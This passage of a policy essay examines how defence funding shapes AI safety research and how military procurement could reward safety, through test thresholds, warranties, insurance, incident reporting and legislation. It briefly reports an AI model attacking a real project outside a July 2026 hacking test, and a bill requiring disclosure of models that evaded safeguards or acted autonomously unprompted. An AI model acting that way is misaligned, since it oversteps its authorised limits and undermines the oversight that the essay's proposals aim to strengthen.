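DARPA justifies the programme by saying that industry neglects problems without immediate commercial uses. This argument is only partly convincing, since several leading developers already have interpretability teams. But DARPA also plans to give academics access to developers' models and computing power, which few universities could afford.

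AI Forge's sponsors describe its benefits partly in terms of performance. Erwin Gianchandani, a senior NSF official, said it will "propel advancements in AI capabilities", and DARPA hopes the research will speed up the adoption of AI. Wanting useful systems is reasonable, but a safety method that lowers the risk of each use can also lead an armed force to use AI far more often. If a method halves the error rate and the military then uses the system three times as much, the number of errors rises by half.

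### Institutes that took up security

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical or biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with developers on voluntary standards and tests models for national security risks.

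These documented changes of remit are weak evidence that defence money changes what safety researchers work on. Both institutes belong to civilian departments, and ministers changed their priorities without the incentive of a military grant. Both also worked on security before their remits changed. They had tested models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities from early on, and the American institute had set up a national security task force with the Pentagon and other agencies in November 2024, under President Biden.

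The British institute has also kept working on alignment. In July 2025, five months after changing its name, it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. Its July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 was meant to be about hacking, but the model attacked a real project outside the test. CAISI works closely with DARPA on AI Forge, which covers interpretability and control. The institutes' public work on bias has more clearly declined than their work on dangerous behaviour.

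OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on military uses in 2024, and Google reversed a similar ban the following year, as The Intercept recounts. Both did so before signing the July 2025 agreements, so money from those agreements cannot have been the direct cause, though the prospect of it may have been. The agreements were meant to affect what the companies built, since the Pentagon hoped that sharing information would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas including cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This is evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of whether any developer moved safety staff to the work.

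### How grants can shape a field

Critics argue that military money influences academics even when it leaves them formally free. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, examined 7,187 Pentagon calls for research proposals from between 2007 and 2023. They used software to search and group the calls, then read selected ones closely.

One example is a fellowship call for "blue sky" research with no specific application in mind, which still requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. Another call, for supposedly basic research on laser sensing, suggests that the results could help artillery find targets. Applicants therefore have a reason to describe their work in these terms, and they may start to think about it that way too.

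Widder and colleagues describe the influence as mutual, because the Pentagon also picks up ideas that academics already find exciting. They also noticed that funding calls repeatedly praise recent progress and then name one remaining problem that justifies more funding. Safety research fits this pattern well, because a sponsor can present unreliability as the last obstacle to a weapon, even though some critics don't want that obstacle removed.

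Their evidence covers what the Pentagon asked for. They say they did not attempt a quantitative analysis, and a call for proposals does not show who applied, what the applicants had worked on before or what they later published. It is therefore reasonable to infer from the incentives that the calls steer researchers, but the evidence does not show it directly. The inference is stronger for universities that rely on the money, such as Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon.

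Language research is a better-documented case. The Pentagon once gave researchers long-term support, but later expected them to compete on benchmarks. This significantly affected the field's direction and culture, according to earlier work that Widder and colleagues cite and that one of them led. Benchmarks make progress visible, but they also encourage researchers to work on whatever is measured. ASIMOV could have the same effect on machine ethics by drawing attention to dilemmas that a computer can score.

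ASIMOV has already brought some academics into military work. *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (ASU News, 2025) reports that scholars at Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales won a multiyear contract for research in military ethics. This would be evidence that defence money displaced other research only if the scholars had given up other work to do it.

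### Secrecy, and what armed forces can offer in return

Defence agencies can offer safety researchers an opponent who is really trying to make the system fail, which civilian funders usually can't. Jamming, camouflage and deliberate deception are ordinary in war. A method that works despite them will probably also help a hospital or a bank, and GARD's public tools show one way such methods can spread. Military funders can also be patient with work that has no immediate market.

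The most useful test cases are the hardest to publish. If SABER finds a reliable way to fool a targeting system, the Pentagon has good reason to keep it secret until somebody fixes the fault. Researchers elsewhere may be using similar models without knowing about the weakness. The full report on Patriot's friendly-fire shootings remained classified, so engineers outside the military had to rely on a summary.

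Secrecy also makes it easy to overstate a result. Other scientists cannot repeat a classified experiment, and a company can tell investors that its method passed a secret test when nobody can check how hard the test was. Secrecy also hurts the careers of young academics, who need publications to get jobs. Carnegie Mellon requires by default that researchers be free to publish military-funded work, but it makes exceptions and allows restricted research in semi-independent units.

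In Belenzon and Cioaca's data, government research contracts led companies to publish slightly more. But those contracts came from all federal agencies, not just defence ones, and a count of papers can't show whether the most important results were left out. A sensible compromise would be to publish the method and the kinds of failure it found, while keeping details of particular weapons secret. DARPA's promises about ASIMOV suggest this is possible, at least for early research.

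Another possible drawback is that some researchers will leave rather than do military work. Staff at several developers have protested, but this doesn't mean they will leave. Those who move to a university may continue the same research, so the field would keep the expertise that the developer loses.

### How to tell whether safety work has been displaced

Measuring displacement by shares of budgets or papers could easily mislead. If a field has 100 safety researchers, 40 of them working on alignment, and defence money attracts 25 newcomers to work on security, alignment's share falls from 40 to 32 percent, although nobody has stopped working on it. If the same money instead pays for 25 people already in the field to move to security, 10 of them from alignment, the number working on alignment falls to 30. Only the second case is displacement, and a fair test would require tracking individual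 researchers.

An economist could adapt the method that Howell and colleagues used on the Air Force competitions. The study would compare the paper subjects of researchers who narrowly won a DARPA or AI Forge grant with those of researchers who narrowly lost, for several years before and after the award decision. If the winners published more on security and just as much on alignment, the money would have added to safety research. If their alignment papers fell relative to the losers', the money would have displaced some of that research. The count would miss secret papers, so the economist would also need to know how much time the winners spent on classified work.

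Agencies already hold much of the data needed to study this question, including applications, scores and awards. Developers and the government institutes could add how many staff work on each kind of safety research and who pays for them. Widder and colleagues' collection covers the Pentagon's calls for proposals but not the awards or what the winners published, and they suggest that a study of the contracts would deepen their work. No one appears to have combined these data for AI safety. Existing studies make it likely that defence money increases research on security and reliability, but they cannot show what other work, if any, researchers have given up for it.

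## What would make safety pay in military procurement?

A military customer can make safety work profitable for a supplier by making it easier to verify, or by having the supplier bear more of the loss when a product fails. Most proposals for military AI take one of these two approaches. Legal limits on use are an exception, because they bind the military and don't depend on a supplier's willingness to lose a sale.

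Moreira Tomei and colleagues argue that a large buyer's standards influence a whole industry, because companies design their products to qualify. Walmart and Apple, for example, use purchasing rules to influence their suppliers' labour conditions and product quality. The Pentagon's standards also influence foreign companies, which have to meet them to win its contracts.

The argument is reasonable, but some of its defence examples are wrong or misleading. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite a US military budget of $916 billion, much of which goes on pay and other things AI companies can't bid for. They describe the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification as an existing technical safety standard for AI, but it covers how well a contractor protects sensitive information, not how a model behaves. They also credit the Apollo programme's success to procurement rules based on the Federal Acquisition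 Regulation, which took effect in 1984, 12 years after the last Moon landing. Apollo did have demanding requirements, but three astronauts died in a capsule fire on the ground in 1967 before NASA and its contractor redesigned the capsule.

The cybersecurity certification is still a useful precedent, because security requirements that nobody checked had not reliably changed what contractors did. At first the Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own security. In 2019 its inspector general found that they weren't consistently applying the controls their contracts required. The Pentagon later created a scheme that uses outside assessors for more sensitive work, and began writing it into contracts in November 2025.

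### Thresholds for new models and updates

A safety threshold is a failure rate above which the military will not accept a model. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest a similar requirement, that companies meet set benchmarks before they can compete for contracts. The Pentagon could add thresholds to the model assessment framework that the 2026 defence act requires. The Institute for Law & AI lists this framework among the act's most important AI provisions.

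Thresholds make safety easier to verify, but the cost rises steeply with the standard. These figures assume 95 percent confidence, no failures during the test, and five minutes for an analyst to judge each response:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed | Analysts' time |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

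The Pentagon could afford to run the first test on almost any model. It would probably have to automate the third test or reserve it for a few dangerous uses.

Strict tests can also reject good products, but longer tests can make this less likely without putting troops at greater risk. Suppose the Pentagon requires fewer than one failure in 100 uses, and a supplier's model fails once in 1,000. The model is ten times better than required, yet a test that allows no failures in 300 trials has a 26 percent chance of rejecting it. If testers instead run 473 trials and allow one failure, they get the same confidence, and the chance of wrongly rejecting the model falls to about 8 percent.

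Updates need their own threshold, because a new version may have faults that the old one lacked. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point to the 510(k) process, through which US regulators clear a medical device if its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Comparing a new model with its predecessor would be quick, but small declines could add up. If each monthly update were allowed to fail 5 percent more often than the last, the failure rate could be about 80 percent higher after a year. Testers should also compare every update with the original standard.

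Delay is the main objection, since Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. But troops can keep using the old version while testers examine the new one, and the Pentagon already controls when it switches. The delay matters most when the new version fixes a serious fault, and officials could allow exceptions in those cases.

Congress is willing to make the use of equipment depend on testing. The negotiated defence bill for 2027, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), prohibits trainee pilots from flying the new T-7 jet until testing and corrective work are done. It also has a section on a test and evaluation repository, which could let one armed service learn from another's results.

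### Payment tied to test results

A safety threshold gives a supplier no reason to do better than the minimum. A buyer can provide that reason by paying more for better results in independent tests.

When the Army bought its first aeroplane, it agreed to pay the Wright brothers $25,000 for a machine that could fly at 40 miles per hour, plus a bonus for each extra mile per hour. In 1909 their plane averaged more than 42, and they received $30,000. The bonus rewarded speed, which was easy to measure, but not safety, even though a crash during the previous year's trials had killed an Army officer.

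Later incentive fees often failed because the Pentagon paid them regardless of how well programmes had gone. In 2005 federal auditors found that it had paid billions of dollars this way. They have since criticised the F-35 fighter programme for paying fees on aircraft that arrived late. The U.S. House of Representatives text includes a section on carrying out the auditors' recommendations about those fees.

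The payment that depends on passing a safety test also has to be large enough to justify the work. Suppose a supplier can spend $1 million to raise its chance of passing from 50 to 90 percent. If the Pentagon holds back $4 million until the model passes, the work is worth $1.6 million to the supplier, more than it costs. If the Pentagon holds back $400,000, a fifth of the roughly $2 million it first committed to each AI developer in 2025, the same work is worth only $160,000.

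For small prototype agreements, the prospect of a production contract is therefore a better incentive than the fee. Officials could add a safety result to the success metrics in these agreements without changing any law.

Tying payment to tests also encourages suppliers to train their models for the tests, so independent testers would have to keep some problems secret and replace them regularly. They would have to count mistaken compliance as well as refusals, or the payment could make the model less safe.

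### Warranties and liability

Buyers have to measure safety before paying under both of those schemes. A warranty takes effect after payment, with the supplier promising to repair or refund a product that turns out to be faulty. If a careful supplier expects $1 million in repairs and a careless one expects $5 million, a full warranty gives the careful supplier a $4 million cost advantage. The buyer doesn't have to know in advance which supplier is careful, but somebody has to notice the failures and trace them to the product.

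A 1984 law required contractors to provide warranties on major weapon systems. Congress repealed it in 1997, after federal auditors reported that the government recovered only a small fraction of what the warranties cost. Contractors had charged for the risk, and the Pentagon often struggled to claim successfully.

AI warranties could have the same problem. A developer could blame a failure on poor data, an unusual prompt or the prime contractor's software. On a classified network, the developer may not be able to see the evidence. A workable warranty would have to be narrow. For example, the developer could promise to replace a model for free if it exceeds a stated error rate on agreed tasks. The warranty would not cover failures on other tasks.

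Commercial suppliers accept this kind of risk when customers insist. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. The best-known indemnities cover copyright claims, which are easier to predict than the consequences of a mistaken airstrike.

Congress could also make suppliers liable for more of the harm their systems cause to outsiders, for example by withholding the government contractor defence from companies that did not complete an independent safety test. That would give suppliers a reason to look for dangers they don't yet know about. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that developers are responsible for the actions of any AI system they create. Her claim is more convincing for a weapon that picks its own targets than for a tool that summarises reports,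 because an officer who reviews a summary makes the decisions that follow from it.

Critics of supplier liability usually argue that suppliers would raise their prices or leave the market. Even with higher prices, liability would still reward safety as long as a safer supplier could charge less than a dangerous one. Departures are a more serious concern, because one accident could cost a small company far more than it earns from the contract. A cap on liability would help, but it would also weaken the incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

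### Insurance

A company that fears such a loss can buy insurance, and insurers have reasons to encourage safety. They can charge careful companies less, refuse to cover careless ones and exclude dangerous uses. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite owners of commercial buildings who installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. They also argue that insurance against cyberattacks has encouraged companies to improve their security, though they say that market is still at an early stage.

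Insurers can assess a roof's condition more easily than a language model's safety. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, and a careless one has a 1 percent chance. Fair annual premiums would be $250,000 and $500,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart might charge both $375,000, so the careful developer would subsidize the careless one. Insurance therefore works best after testing has improved enough for insurers to distinguish between them.

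Moreira Tomei and colleagues point out that many AI products also rely on the same few models. One fault could produce claims from many customers at once, whereas an insurer usually counts on most of its customers having no loss in a given year. The researchers suggest catastrophe bonds, which move some of an insurer's risk to investors, as a backstop.

In the military market, ordinary insurance policies also commonly exclude losses from war, and secrecy can keep insurers from learning about past accidents. Suppliers have little reason to buy cover for losses they would never have to pay, including those the government has agreed to indemnify. The Pentagon could encourage safety by indemnifying only companies that pass independent tests and bear the first part of any loss. Insurance is unlikely to make much difference unless suppliers are liable for some losses themselves.

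### Reporting failures and near misses

Accident records would help testers, insurers and buyers. The log of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate committee's draft defence bill would mainly make safety easier to verify.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want suppliers to report as well. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes their 18-page bill, which would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. Such a company would have to:

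- report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovering them;
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material;
- disclose past cases in which its models evaded safeguards or took unprompted autonomous action;
- certify at least every 90 days that its information is still accurate.

The sponsors emphasise different dangers. Banks told Vincent that adversaries want to steal American technology, while Gillibrand warned of "catastrophic consequences" from using powerful AI without guardrails. Focusing on security has allowed them to work together, which they might not have done if the issue were limits on military use.

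The bill's effect could depend heavily on how officials measure a deal's value. If they counted only committed money, the 2025 agreements would fall far below the threshold, despite their $200 million ceilings.

The deadlines also start when a company discovers a problem or decides that it is material, which could discourage the company from looking for problems. The military itself would have to report failures in the field, because developers often can't see them.

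People may hide mistakes if reporting them leads to punishment. Civil aviation offers a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly. A military system could similarly protect operators and suppliers who report near misses quickly, while penalising suppliers who conceal them.

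### Would strict requirements drive good suppliers away?

Military lawyer Andrew Bowne's doctoral thesis at the University of Adelaide, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), examines what AI companies want from the Pentagon. Bowne first surveyed business decision-makers at AI companies of varying size, maturity, location and experience of defence work, then interviewed some of them to find out why they had answered as they did.

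The companies saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. They preferred negotiable contracts that the Pentagon awarded promptly and that let them change the product as they learned more. They disliked fixed requirements and regulations unfamiliar in the commercial market. Bowne recommends using other transaction agreements more often and wants Congress to broaden the Pentagon's authority to use them.

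This is a warning against long lists of technical requirements, but it isn't good evidence against safety thresholds. A rule that a model must fail less than once in 1,000 uses leaves the developer free to decide how to achieve that, unlike a rule that requires a particular set of documents. Bowne's companies would probably have disliked the Orange Book's paperwork too.

Bowne finished the thesis in February 2023, before the Pentagon made its agreements with the leading language model developers. He recorded what managers say they prefer, which may differ from what they would accept for a large contract. A general dislike of strict contracts also doesn't show whether the companies that walk away are careful or careless. If the tests are good, careful companies should be more willing to stay, because they can then prove that they are better.

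Safety is harder to make profitable for small companies. Moreira Tomei and colleagues concede that the cost of complying with defence standards can keep competitors out. A $1 million safety evaluation would take half of a $2 million prototype contract but only 1 percent of a $100 million production contract. The Pentagon could pay for the tests itself and apply the strictest ones only before production. Companies would then keep the flexibility they want during development, and the Pentagon would get the evidence it needs before troops depend on the product.

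### Common terms among suppliers

If only one supplier insists on a safety limit, it may lose the sale to a rival. If all the leading suppliers insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon would have to accept it, persuade one of them to drop it, or do without their models. Common terms work by removing the reward for dropping a limit. They don't make safety easier to verify or shift any losses.

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, but that request does not replace an agreement among the companies.

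Such an agreement could break American antitrust law, even if its purpose is safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. An agreement not to supply AI for mass surveillance would differ from both because it would not concern prices, but companies would be unwise to rely on that difference without legal advice.

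Suppliers that jointly refused to allow a lawful use of their products might also be excluded under the supply chain law, after the ruling reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

Suppliers would be safer developing common terms with the government. Bowne recommends that the Pentagon work with companies, academics and foreign partners on an ethical framework for AI. In August 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that technology companies were proposing safety measures to the White House, hoping to keep their federal contracts. The measures were secret, so the public could not judge whether they protected people or mainly protected sales.

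### Limits set by law

A legislature can remove the competitive problem completely by making the same limit apply to everyone. Members of Congress proposed at least seven relevant bills in 2026:

| Bill | Proposed | Main provisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | March | No autonomous killing without human authorisation, no spying on Americans, no nuclear launches by AI | Introduced |
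| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | June | Limits on most fully autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and nuclear uses | No co-sponsors when announced; parts planned as amendments |
| S. 4682 (Kelly) | June | Human judgement and responsibility in the use of force | Sent to committee; Senate defence bill includes large parts |
| S. 4697 (Schiff) | June | Design and safety rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Sent to committee |
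| S. 4707 (Coons and Reed) | June | Testing, human override, two levels of risk, no mass surveillance inside the US | Main basis for the Senate defence bill's AI rules |
| House bill on AI weapons | July | Human oversight of lethal force and checks on AI-generated targets | Announced with bipartisan support |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (Banks and Gillibrand) | October | Reporting by large AI contractors | Proposed |

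The annual defence bill is the best chance to make any of this law. The Senate committee sent its version to the full Senate in mid-June, and the House passed its own on 22 July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Congress still had to vote on the negotiated text.

The Senate draft went well beyond testing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. It would also ban lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association noted that the draft omitted Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. The House committee's version left the Pentagon more discretion.

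Democratic Senator Elissa Slotkin took the inclusion of such limits in the Senate's starting text as a sign that the parties agreed on them. "It wouldn't have made it in there if it were a controversial thing," she told NOTUS (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*).

Supporters of legislation argue that elected representatives should decide questions about killing and surveillance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out that the Pentagon can rewrite its directive at any time "with no vote in Congress". Contracts are even less democratic, since a few executives and officials negotiate them and usually keep most of the text secret. Hegseth objects to unelected technology executives setting limits, which is a good argument for letting Congress set them.

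The Pentagon has replied that its guidelines already prohibit mass surveillance and machines that decide on their own to kill, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. But Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, so a clear law would settle whether the military may use them. If the guidelines do already set these limits, putting them into law would change little for the Pentagon.

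The draft laws are not always clear either. The Senate text takes its phrase about human judgment from the directive, which doesn't define it. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal argued that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems". Exceptions can matter as much. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the House bill would, for five years, make commanders check AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI, but would exempt missile defence, including systems such as Patriot.

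Critics say, with some justification, that legislation is too slow for AI. Slotkin introduced her bill in March, and Congress was still working on that year's defence bill in December, by which time developers had released several new models. OpenAI and the Pentagon, by contrast, agreed on new surveillance wording within days of the first public criticism. A detailed technical standard written into law could be out of date before it took effect.

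A limit on how AI is used goes out of date more slowly than a technical standard. For example, a ban on AI deciding to launch a nuclear weapon means the same thing whichever models are on sale. Congress can also correct mistakes each year through the annual defence bill. The summary of the *AI Guardrails Act* from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office (2026) argues that law should "anticipate" technological change as well as keep up with it.

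Contracts are better suited to limits that depend on a particular model's reliability, because testers and developers can revise them with each version. Congress can also write a limit that ends when the evidence improves. The Coons and Reed bill would require human oversight and a manual override only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). Such a limit would give suppliers a strong reason to prove their systems reliable, since proof would open a larger market. It would also put great pressure on whoever decided that a system had reached the threshold, so that decision should belong to testers who neither sell the system nor want to use it.
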